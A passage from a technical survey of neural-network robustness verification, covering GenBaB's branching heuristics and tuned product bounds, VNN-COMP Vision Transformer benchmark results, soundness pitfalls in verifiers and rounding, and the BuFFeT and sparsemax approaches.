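The choice of neuron can decide whether a split achieves anything. In the two-neuron ReLU network used earlier to explain CROWN, splitting z₁ left one half with a bound of −0.25, and the proof needed a multiplier. Splitting z₂ instead gives

h ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 0.25 where z₂ < 0,  
h ≥ 2x₂ + 0.25 where z₂ ≥ 0.

Both bounds have a minimum of 0.25 over the ball, so this split verifies the instance immediately.

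The most accurate way to find such a neuron would be to try every split and compute the resulting bound, but this is far too slow for a network with thousands of candidates. GenBaB instead estimates these bounds with a score called BBPS (bound propagation with shortcuts). To find the range of a neuron z, the initial pass computed two linear functions of the pixels, one below z and one above it, and GenBaB keeps both to use in the shortcut.

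To score a split of z, GenBaB updates the relaxations of the operations that take z as input. With stored results for the later layers, this gives a bound Az + c on the margin for each half. BBPS then replaces z with its stored lower function if A is positive, or its upper function if A is negative, which avoids the usual backward propagation through all the earlier layers. The result depends only on the pixels, and its minimum over the ball has the usual closed form. GenBaB then looks for the neuron whose worse half has the highest estimated bound.

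The estimate can be looser than the bound from full propagation, because switching early to functions of the input prevents errors from cancelling. But the score only affects the order of the search, so a poor estimate can slow the search but can't produce a false proof.

BaBSR, an older score for ReLU networks, simplifies further. It goes back only one layer, drops every term that depends on the neurons there, and keeps the constant. It therefore gives two splits with the same constant the same score, even if their dropped terms are very different. Shi and colleagues found that these terms matter much more in networks with curved operations than in ReLU networks. On a small convolutional ReLU network, BBPS verified 46.0% of 1,000 instances and BaBSR verified 45.6%.

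The stored functions are manageable for the 32 × 32 pixel photographs in these experiments. On ViT-Base, they would have the same memory problem as the forward bounds of the first transformer verifier. The functions for the GELU inputs alone would take nearly nine terabytes.

### A tunable mix of planes for products

Shi and colleagues also improved the bounds that GenBaB computes for each subproblem. For a product xy, GenBaB uses a weighted average of the two lower planes as the lower bound and a weighted average of the two upper planes as the upper bound. It tunes the weights to each instance, whereas the first transformer verifier used fixed planes.

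For the lower bound, it gives the first plane a weight α between 0 and 1 and the second the remaining weight:

xy ≥ α(l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y) + (1 − α)(u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y).

Collecting terms gives the coefficients

αl_y + (1 − α)u_y for x,  
αl_x + (1 − α)u_x for y,

and the constant −αl_x l_y − (1 − α)u_x u_y. The upper bound has its own weight, γ. Its two planes are u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y and l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y, so the coefficients are

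γu_y + (1 − γ)l_y for x,  
γl_x + (1 − γ)u_x for y,

and the constant is −γl_x u_y − (1 − γ)u_x l_y.

A weighted average of the two planes can give a tighter bound than either plane alone. Let x lie between 1 and 2 and y between −1 and 1, and suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on xy − 1.5y. The first plane gives −x − 0.5y + 1 and the second gives x + 0.5y − 2, each with a minimum of −1.5. With equal weights, the terms in x and y cancel and the bound is −0.5, which is the true minimum.

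These planes are the weighted averages that Huang and colleagues later tuned for text classifiers. For GELU, Shi and colleagues tune the point where the lower tangent touches the curve. For sine, they tune the tangent points of both bounds where the chord is not valid. The "without splitting" results below already include all this tuning.

### Feedforward networks

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1/255. Shi and colleagues trained the networks on adversarial examples at that radius because ordinarily trained networks are too fragile to verify unless the radius is much smaller.

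For each network, they then removed the test images that plain CROWN could verify, because these were too easy, and those on which a PGD attack succeeded. They kept at most the first 100 of the remaining images. The results therefore measure success on hard cases rather than certified accuracy, which would count all test images.

The table gives the number of verified instances out of 100. A 4×500 network has four layers of 500 neurons. Basic splitting uses BaBSR and always cuts at the midpoint.

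| Network | Without splitting | Basic splitting | With BBPS | With BBPS and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
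| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

The total number of verified instances rises from 271 without splitting to 361 with basic splitting, 531 with BBPS, and 558 with both BBPS and the table. Choosing which neuron to split therefore matters more overall than choosing where to cut. GELU is a partial exception. On the smallest GELU network, BBPS adds ten instances and the table adds another eight, and on the largest, the full method verifies no more instances than basic splitting.

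The number of parts also matters for sine. The earlier version, which usually cut a range into three equal parts, verified 64, 37 and 25 instances on the three sine networks, slightly more than the later version with optimised two-way cuts. With three parts, BaBSR alone verified 54 instances on the smallest sine network, compared with 9 for basic splitting in the table. The large gain from BBPS on sine networks may therefore depend on cutting ranges in two. On the GELU networks, the later version verified 13, 12 and 2 more instances than the earlier one.

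Shi and colleagues also tested 4×100 networks at larger radii:

| Activation | 2/255, without splitting | 2/255, GenBaB | 8/255, without splitting | 8/255, GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 33 | 56 | 16 | 37 |
| Tanh | 15 | 26 | 11 | 19 |
| Sine | 11 | 65 | 2 | 22 |
| GELU | 39 | 65 | 34 | 35 |

At 8/255, splitting verifies only one more instance for GELU. However, the counts at different radii are for different problems. GenBaB verified more instances on the sine network at 2/255 than at 1/255, which would be surprising if the network and images were the same.

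Splitting helps less when the initial bounds are very loose. On eight sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits, GenBaB raised the number of verified cases from 553 to 585 out of 800. At most 766 could be verified, because attacks had found counterexamples for the rest. Shi and colleagues suggest that the bounds were loose because these networks, which came from earlier work, were not trained for robustness. Another verifier had reported 96 proofs for one sigmoid network, but the attack had found counterexamples for all but 92 images, so at least four of those proofs must have been wrong.

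The extra proofs take longer. On the three fully connected sigmoid networks in this group, the earlier version took an average of 5.5 seconds per verified instance, compared with 1.8 without splitting and 140 for the multi-neuron verifier PRIMA. Each average covers only the instances that verifier solved, so solving hard instances that others leave undecided raises a verifier's average.

### Four small Vision Transformers

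Shi and colleagues trained four Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 with one or two layers and three or six attention heads. They don't name the type of normalisation, but they list squares, square roots and divisions among the models' operations. Softmax doesn't use squares or square roots, so the normalisation most likely divides by the standard deviation, unlike in the text models from the first study of transformer verification.

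The radius, filter and time limit are the same as for the feedforward networks. Fewer than 100 images per network passed the filter. The last row of the table, the PGD upper limit, gives the number for each network.

| Method | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Without splitting | 1 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 22 |
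| Earlier version | 15 | 34 | 28 | 24 | 101 |
| GenBaB | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 | 242 |
| PGD upper limit | 67 | 92 | 72 | 69 | 300 |

GenBaB verified 81% of the instances for which the attack found no adversarial example. The share was 76% for the one-layer models and 86% for the two-layer models. But the filter selected different images for each network, so the difference doesn't show that depth makes verification easier.

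The filter also makes the weaker methods look worse than they are, because it removes every image that plain CROWN can verify. DeepT may be able to verify many of those images, so its total of 2 shows only that it rarely succeeds where CROWN fails.

The certified accuracy of the four transformers is unknown because Shi and colleagues don't report how many images they started with or how many of those CROWN verified. If they started with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, CROWN and the attack had settled more than 99% of them for each network before GenBaB ran. If they started with only a few hundred, the hard cases left for GenBaB made up a much larger share.

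In a separate comparison without this filter, Shi and colleagues ran GenBaB on the three small attention networks for handwritten digits from Wei and colleagues' study of softmax bounds, using 500 test images and a radius of 0.02.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | Without splitting | GenBaB | PGD upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
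| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

The counts for Wei and colleagues match their published percentages for a radius of 5/256 (about 0.0195), so the two methods may have been tested at slightly different radii. On the small and medium networks, GenBaB comes within 24 images of the upper limit. On the large network, half of the 500 images remain undecided, although it has only one attention layer. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN verified fewer images on this network than Wei and colleagues did with their softmax bounds, so better relaxations and splitting may well complement each other.

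### How much of the gain comes from ReLU

The step from 22 to 242 verified instances suggests that splitting products, exponentials and divisions makes a great difference to Vision Transformers. But these four models use ReLU in the MLP where a standard Vision Transformer uses GELU, and splitting ReLUs was already possible before GenBaB. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with splits on ReLUs only:

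| Method | 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 layer, 6 heads | 2 layers, 3 heads | 2 layers, 6 heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU splits only | 47 | 70 | 63 | 55 | 235 |
| GenBaB | 49 | 72 | 65 | 56 | 242 |

Splitting adds 220 instances, of which 213 can be gained by splitting only ReLUs. Splitting the other nonlinear operations as well adds the remaining seven. Choosing the ReLUs with BBPS gave the same count as choosing them with FSB, the standard method in α,β-CROWN for ReLU networks.

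The way ReLUs were split may also explain why the earlier version verified only 101 instances. The attack limits and the results without splitting are the same in both versions, so the networks and images probably are too. If the earlier version split ReLUs into three equal parts, as it usually did with other functions, the split points would seldom fall at zero, and one part would still contain the bend. For the later table, GenBaB always splits a ReLU at zero.

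The small gain from other splits may reflect how little each split achieves, rather than attention being easy to bound. Splitting one factor of a product only halves the gap between the planes. A transformer also has a great many products, and only a limited number of splits fit in 300 seconds.

Results for LSTMs, which contain products, sigmoids and tanhs but no ReLUs, fit this explanation. On three LSTM image classifiers, GenBaB raised the number of verified instances from 107 to 118, out of at most 298 that could be verified. The smallest sigmoid network gained 30 instances out of 100, so S-shaped activations alone don't explain the poor result. Recurrence could be another cause, because an LSTM repeats the same operations and the bounds get looser with each step.

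Networks without ReLUs show the benefit of general splitting most clearly, because a method restricted to ReLUs can't split anything in them. GenBaB's gains on these networks come entirely from splitting curved functions. It raised the number of verified instances from 10 to 117 out of 300 on the three sine networks, and from 104 to 186 on the three GELU networks. On a residual network with GELU, at a radius of 2/255, it raised the number from 24 to 74.

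A benchmark from power engineering lies between the two cases. It tests whether a network's operating plan for power plants satisfies physical constraints, and the calculation involves ReLUs, sigmoids, sines, squares and products. An attack found a violation in one of the 23 instances. Of the other 22, α,β-CROWN verified 16 without splitting. With ReLU splits only, it verified 18 using FSB and 21 using BBPS. GenBaB verified all 22. Here too, splitting only ReLUs gave most of the improvement when BBPS chose the splits.

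A standard Vision Transformer has no ReLUs to split, so the 213 proofs gained from ReLU splits have no direct equivalent there. The results on feedforward and residual networks suggest that GELU splits could replace part of that gain, but with more computation, because each GELU stays curved after every split. Shi and colleagues did not test a transformer with GELU.

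## The Vision Transformer benchmark in the yearly verification competition

GenBaB's developers tested it on Vision Transformers they had trained themselves. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares tools from different research groups under common rules. It has taken place every year since 2020 and has included a Vision Transformer benchmark since 2023.

A tool receives 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that contains GenBaB, won again in 2025 and 2026.

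### Two very small transformers

The α,β-CROWN team also designed the Vision Transformer benchmark, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmark consists of two networks that sort the small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The table compares them with ViT-Base.

| | First network | Second network | ViT-Base |
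|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Input values | 3,072 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 |
| Patches | 4 | 16 | 196 |
| Accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images | 59.78% | 62.21% | – |

The two networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The weight matrices in ViT-Base's twelve layers have about 85 million, more than a thousand times as many. If the small networks use a class token as ViT-Base does, one computes 150 attention scores per image and the other 2,601, compared with 5.6 million in ViT-Base. The designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training.

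Both networks were trained on adversarial examples, the first with a radius of 2/255 and the second with 1/255. The second network's training objective also included a small term that rewards tight interval bounds, which tends to make a network easier to verify.

All instances use a radius of 1/255. As in the GenBaB experiments, the designers removed the images that a plain CROWN-like method could easily verify and those on which a PGD attack succeeded. For this benchmark, the attack used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network. A tool has 100 seconds per instance, a third of what Shi and colleagues allowed in their GenBaB experiments. The 200 instances can take up to 5.6 hours, within the competition's limit of six hours per benchmark.

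Because of this selection, the number of solved instances doesn't give the networks' certified accuracy. Misclassified images can't count towards certified accuracy, so it can't exceed 62.21% even for the better of the two networks.

A convolutional network in another of the 2026 benchmarks has passed that figure at twice the radius. α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images for this network at 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The network's accuracy on unperturbed images was 83.54%. The comparison is a little unfair because the convolutional network came from recent work on training for certified accuracy, while the transformers date from 2023 and were built to test verifiers. Still, the benchmark's transformers are small and weak classifiers.

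### Who entered, and who could not

In 2025, the benchmark was in the competition's extended track, for problems that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the regular track. Going by the lists of entries in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), only two of the seven tools ran on it, α,β-CROWN and the French zonotope-based verifier PyRAT. In 2026, the benchmark moved to the regular track, and eight of thirteen tools entered.

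Two of the five tools that were not run on this benchmark were built for other networks. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, and nnenum was also built for ReLU networks. SobolBox treats the network as a black box and searches for counterexamples. It sometimes reports that a property holds, but its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". No reason is given for CORA or Agate. Agate was an early version that relied on interval bounds, which are very loose for transformers.

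Two of the eight tools that entered, NNV and SuperSimple, solved nothing. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images that PGD or CROWN can settle, so α-CROWN was the only step that could help.

### The results of 2026

The table shows how many instances each tool proved or disproved in 2026. It also includes two benchmarks of residual convolutional networks (ResNets), CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which likewise have 200 instances with 100 seconds each. A dash means the tool did not enter or solved nothing.

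| Tool | Vision Transformers: proved | CIFAR-100: proved | CIFAR-100: disproved | TinyImageNet: proved | TinyImageNet: disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 35 | 14 | – | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 127 | 33 | 139 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 125 | 33 | 139 | 39 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 88 | 31 | 75 | 35 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 104 | 33 | 100 | 36 |
| n2v | 20 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 35 |
| Bright | – | 89 | 33 | 104 | 36 |
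| NNV | – | 93 | 12 | 80 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | 0 | 33 | 0 | 35 |

No tool disproved a single instance of the Vision Transformer benchmark, so every solved instance there is a claimed proof.

ACT, a framework from the University of New South Wales, is credited with solving all 200 instances. This is unexpected given its other results. It solved 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances, less than a third of α,β-CROWN's share, and none on TinyImageNet. It also received ten penalties on two other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues neither question nor explain the result. It may be correct, since the attacks had found no counterexample for any of these images, but no other tool came close to solving all 200. Removing ACT's score on this benchmark would not change the overall ranking of the thirteen tools.

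The 20 answers from n2v may not all be proofs. Besides sound methods, the tool offers conformal inference, which uses random samples to estimate a range that contains the network's output with high probability. The results don't show which method produced the answers, although n2v proved nothing on either ResNet benchmark.

That leaves α,β-CROWN with the most proofs among tools whose results fit their performance elsewhere, at 61.5%. Vibecheck follows at 55.5%, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved about a third. α,β-CROWN may have had some advantage because its developers designed the benchmark, but the networks have been public since 2023, so every team could tune its tool to them.

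### Small transformers and large ResNets

α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet instances. Part of the difference from its 61.5% on Vision Transformers comes from counterexamples, which are usually quick to find. Without the instances it disproved, α,β-CROWN proved 76% on CIFAR-100 and 86% on TinyImageNet, which is still clearly more than on the transformers.

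The ResNets are also much larger. They have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, at least 33 times as many as either transformer, and 17 or 19 convolutional layers. So the transformers are harder to verify despite being far smaller. Architecture is only one possible reason. The developers of the CIFAR-100 networks used CROWN bounds in training, which makes a network easier to verify with methods of the same family. The first transformer was trained without such bounds, and the second with only the weak interval term.

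The number of parameters doesn't by itself determine whether a network can be verified. VGGNet-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters, more than ViT-Base, and takes the same number of input values, 150,528. α,β-CROWN verified all 18 of its instances in 2026. VGGNet-16 consists of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, and some instances perturb one pixel while others perturb the whole image. A verifier can verify a very large network if few of its inputs change or if most of its neurons stay on one side of zero.

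The number of perturbed inputs also affects how hard a transformer is to verify. The competition's cGAN benchmark has networks that generate a picture of a road and estimate the distance to the car in front. Some of these are Vision Transformers, and the largest network has 68 million parameters. But only five input values vary, so a verifier can split the input ranges. Halving all five ranges gives 32 smaller problems, whereas halving all 3,072 input ranges of a CIFAR-10 image gives 2³⁰⁷². In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 cGAN instances.

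### Clip-and-Verify

α,β-CROWN has changed since the GenBaB experiments. In 2025, its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which uses linear constraints to discard parts of a subproblem that need no further work and to tighten the intermediate bounds in the rest.

The two-neuron ReLU network from the introduction to CROWN shows how this can help. Its first lower bound on the margin was

h ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.25,

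with both pixels between 0 and 1. The minimum of this bound is −0.25, so the proof failed. But the bound is positive over most of the square, and no counterexample can lie there. Any counterexample must satisfy

0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ ≤ 0.25,

which is possible only if x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is at most 1/6. The verifier can therefore clip the square to this smaller rectangle.

In the rectangle, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most −1/3, so the first ReLU always outputs 0. The second neuron's input, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, is at most 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, and the proof succeeds without splitting a neuron or tuning a slope.

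For images, one constraint seldom shrinks the ball much. It can shorten a pixel's range only if that pixel alone can raise the bound by more than the amount missing for a proof. In the example, the missing amount is 0.25, while x₁ can raise the bound by 0.5 and x₂ by 1.5. In an image with 3,072 input values, each value can usually raise the bound only slightly, so clipping the ball helps only when the bound is already close to zero. The constraints can still rule out combinations of pixel values, which a verifier can use to tighten the bounds on neurons inside the network. GenBaB did not do this, because it did not update the bounds on later neurons after a split.

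In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN say that clipping more than halved both the problem size and the running time in the verification of neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controller keeps a system stable. These functions have few inputs (six in the competition's own benchmark), so clipping should suit them particularly well. The developers give no such figure for Vision Transformers, and the competition doesn't test α,β-CROWN with and without clipping.

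### A verifier written by a language model

Vibecheck came second overall in 2026 with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a person describes the software in ordinary language and a model writes it. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers.

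The tool combines known techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and tuned slopes for ReLU relaxations. It also has a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards, which its makers describe as "maybe new". It proved only 12 fewer Vision Transformer instances than α,β-CROWN, whose developers had worked on transformer verification for years.

Its description includes slope tuning for ReLUs but no branching rules for products and exponentials like GenBaB's. If the benchmark's transformers use ReLU in the MLP, this is consistent with the GenBaB experiments, where ReLU splits accounted for nearly all the additional proofs.

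Soundness is a greater concern than usual for Vibecheck because a language model wrote its code, and a subtle mistake in one relaxation could produce false proofs. In the regular track, tools found counterexamples for more than a thousand properties, and a tool loses 150 points for each false proof of a property with a valid counterexample. Vibecheck finished without a penalty, whereas α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT had 94. This is reassuring overall, but it tested little of the code that bounds softmax and products, because almost all the properties with counterexamples concern networks without attention.

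### A benchmark without false properties

The Vision Transformer benchmark can't fill that gap because its designers removed the images on which an attack succeeded. They acknowledge that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. A program that answered "proved" for all 200 instances without analyzing them would have received full marks. On CIFAR-100, where the designers deliberately kept some images with adversarial examples, the same program would have scored −3,280 points or lower, gaining 10 points for each of at most 167 instances and losing 150 for each of at least 33.

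Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the verifier Marabou was unsound on the transformer benchmark. Marabou first computes bounds, then passes the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which searches for an input in the ball that the network misclassifies. If the constraints are infeasible, no such input exists and the property is proved. But on the transformers, which contain softmax and products of varying quantities, Gurobi could return "infeasible" even where counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem, and Marabou's developers were still looking for a solution when the report appeared.

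Attacks can expose such errors when a test still contains false properties. In the GenBaB experiments, another verifier had reported 96 proofs for the sigmoid network, but attacks showed that at most 92 were possible. On the transformer benchmark, attacks leave all 200 properties possible to prove by construction, so no count of proofs can exceed the limit and reveal an error.

SoundnessBench addresses the problem by using counterexamples that its designers know but that attacks have difficulty finding. It comes from a 2024 paper by Zhou, Xu and colleagues. The designers of the transformer benchmark refer to this paper for soundness tests that include Vision Transformers. If a tool reports that it has proved a property with such a counterexample, the result is false, even if every PGD attack fails.

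The competition's version contains only a feedforward network and a residual network, both with ReLU. Of its 60 instances in 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 14 and found valid counterexamples for 45, while Vibecheck proved 14 and found them for 39. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, all on instances for which another tool had found a valid counterexample. The results don't show whether each penalty was for a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

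This version includes no transformer, so the competition has no hidden counterexamples for testing the attention bounds. Some networks in the cGAN benchmark are transformers, and tools found counterexamples for 12 of the benchmark's 21 properties, so it provides a limited check. It wouldn't reveal an error that appears only when thousands of pixels vary.

### Contradictory answers and rounding

Even a benchmark with false properties can expose an unsound tool only if the organisers can decide which tool is right when two disagree. This did not always work in 2025. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, the organisers credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 instances must have counted as both proved and disproved, yet neither tool was penalised. NNV's developers state that one of their methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which could explain the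 large number of proofs. In 2026, NNV was credited with only 93 proofs on this benchmark.

SoundnessBench had a similar contradiction. α,β-CROWN was credited with counterexamples for all 50 instances in 2025, while CORA was credited with 18 proofs, again without penalties.

Ladner and colleagues describe one way such a pair of answers can arise. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, but a tolerance on the input enlarges the ball. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 would increase a radius of 1/255 by about 2.5%. One tool may then correctly prove robustness for the original ball while another finds a misclassified image just outside it, and both answers count as correct.

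The organisers changed the rule in 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof receives a penalty. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used against other tools.

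The tolerance on the output remains because computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, (100 million + 1) − 100 million gives 0, while (100 million − 100 million) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute slightly different logits for the same image. When the margin is close to zero, one may classify the image correctly and the other incorrectly.

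Rounding can also invalidate a proof. The relaxations for softmax, products and ReLU are sound for exact real numbers, but a verifier computes them with rounded ones. A computed lower bound of 0.000001 on the margin might be slightly negative in exact arithmetic. To prevent this error, a verifier must round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which takes more computation. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on a CPU but not on a GPU. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and 64-bit arithmetic makes rounding errors much smaller but does not eliminate them.

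A sound proof about real numbers also does not establish how the deployed program behaves, because that program rounds too. The organisers' fixed environment makes the decision reproducible, but, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, it computes one rounded version of the network, which may differ from the exact function that verifiers analyse.

Their longer-term goal is a different safeguard, which would require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Only the checker would then have to be correct, and it could be much simpler than a verifier. For a Vision Transformer, it would need to confirm the relaxation of every product, exponential, division and activation function.

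## Making ReLU methods fit: ReLU-based refinement and modified transformers

GenBaB extends the verifier to cover every operation in a transformer. Other researchers keep the methods that work well on ReLU networks and adapt the problem to them. Liu and colleagues leave the network unchanged and use ReLUs to express the bounds on products. More often, researchers change the network before training, replacing softmax, GELU or layer normalisation with something easier to verify.

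### A ReLU inside the product bound

The first transformer verifier bounded each product xy in attention with one plane from below and one from above. A second plane on each side is just as tight on average, and using both would give tighter bounds, since the larger of two lower bounds is still a lower bound. But the larger of two planes has a crease where they cross, and bound propagation requires linear bounds. Carrying both planes separately doesn't work either, because the number of combinations doubles with every product.

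BuFFeT, the method of Liu and colleagues, describes the crease with a ReLU. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes and L₁ and L₂ the two lower ones, then

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)  
max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

The ReLU is 0 where U₁ is the smaller upper plane, which leaves U₁ unchanged. Where U₂ is smaller, the ReLU equals U₁ − U₂, and subtracting this from U₁ gives U₂.

In both formulas the ReLU tightens the bound. Replacing it with something smaller therefore loses precision but keeps the bound sound. The line αz never lies above ReLU(z) if α is between 0 and 1, so the verifier can use

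(1 − α)U₁ + αU₂

as an upper bound, and the same mixture of L₁ and L₂ as a lower one. Both are planes. With α = 0 they are the planes of the first transformer verifier, and with α = 1 they are the other pair.

Suppose a single pixel t between 0 and 1 raises a query entry x = t and lowers a key entry y = 1 − t. Both entries range from 0 to 1, and the two upper planes for xy are simply x and y. Either plane alone allows the product to reach 1. The ReLU form is t − ReLU(2t − 1), and with α = 0.5 it becomes

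t − 0.5(2t − 1) = 0.5.

The true maximum of t(1 − t) is 0.25, so the mixture removes two thirds of the error.

These mixtures are the same weighted averages that Shi and colleagues had already built into GenBaB. With the ReLU form, any method for choosing the slope of a ReLU's lower line can also be used to choose a plane for a product. Liu and colleagues expect more ReLU techniques to carry over.

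Splitting the new ReLU at zero would gain little here. The bound becomes t on the left half and 1 − t on the right half, and its maximum is still 0.5. Splitting an ordinary ReLU removes the error of the chord above it, but the product bounds never use that chord. To get below 0.5, the verifier has to change the planes, which it can do by splitting the range of x, as GenBaB does. For x up to 0.5, the upper planes become x and 0.5y. Adding one third of the first to two thirds of the second gives an upper bound of t/3 + (1 − t)/3, which is 1/3 for every t. The other half of the range also gives 1/3.

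### Choosing the slopes

Liu and colleagues adapt from ReLU networks two ways of choosing α. One is CROWN's rule, which sets α to 1 if the upper input limit u is larger than |l| and to 0 if it is smaller.

For products, if the verifier computes the range from the limits of x and y alone, u and |l| both equal the product of the two widths. In the example, 2t − 1 runs from −1 to 1. The rule can therefore favour one plane only if the range comes from bounds that track how x and y depend on the same input. The formulas in the paper use the limits of the separate factors, yet the rule's results differ from the baseline's, so the code presumably computes the ranges differently or breaks ties in favour of the second plane.

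The other way is to treat every α as a free parameter, as α-CROWN does. An optimiser lowers log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the lower bound on the margin, and stops as soon as m is positive. Each step takes about as long as a full run with fixed planes.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on sentiment classifiers for SST and Yelp. For each dataset, they used four transformers with one, two, three and six layers, all with eight attention heads and a hidden size of 512. They also used a four-layer TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. They ran 140 verification tasks on each of the ten models, allowing one word's embedding to move within an ℓ1 ball. The baseline was the 2020 mixed backward and forward method of Shi and colleagues, which uses fixed planes.

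With one layer, the certified radii were about the same as the baseline's on SST and slightly larger on Yelp. With six layers, the rule certified radii up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and the optimised version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The table gives the average time in seconds to find the largest certified radius.

| Model | SST: fixed | SST: rule | SST: optimised | Yelp: fixed | Yelp: rule | Yelp: optimised |
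|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 78 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175 |

The rule adds little time but sometimes certifies a smaller radius than the baseline, on the six-layer Yelp model and on both TinyBERTs. The optimised version did worse than the baseline on only one task. It starts from random slopes, so it may need hundreds of steps to catch up. In one example, its margin bound became positive after about 100 steps but exceeded the bound from the fixed planes only after about 600. Starting at α = 0 and keeping the best result would prevent it from doing worse than the baseline, and Liu and colleagues list starting from the baseline's slopes as future work.

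The factors of 1.8 and 3.6 are the largest gains, not typical ones. Huang and colleagues measured average gains below 10% for the same weighted averages, though with a different norm and baseline. Liu and colleagues ran a small test at a fixed radius on their three-layer SST model. On average, tuning the planes improved the margin bound by 0.46%, using the log-sum-exp softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues improved it by 1.18%, and doing both improved it by 1.61%. The gains nearly add up because the two methods reduce different errors. Liu and colleagues did not test BuFFeT on an image classifier or compare it with α,β-CROWN, which already tunes these planes and can also split.

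### Sparsemax and exact verification

BuFFeT still has to relax the exponentials and the division in softmax. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, avoided both by using transformers with sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that consists of linear pieces. It turns scores s_j into weights

a_j = max(s_j − τ, 0),

where the threshold τ makes the weights add up to one. For the scores 1, 0.5 and −1, τ is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Unlike softmax, sparsemax can ignore a token completely.

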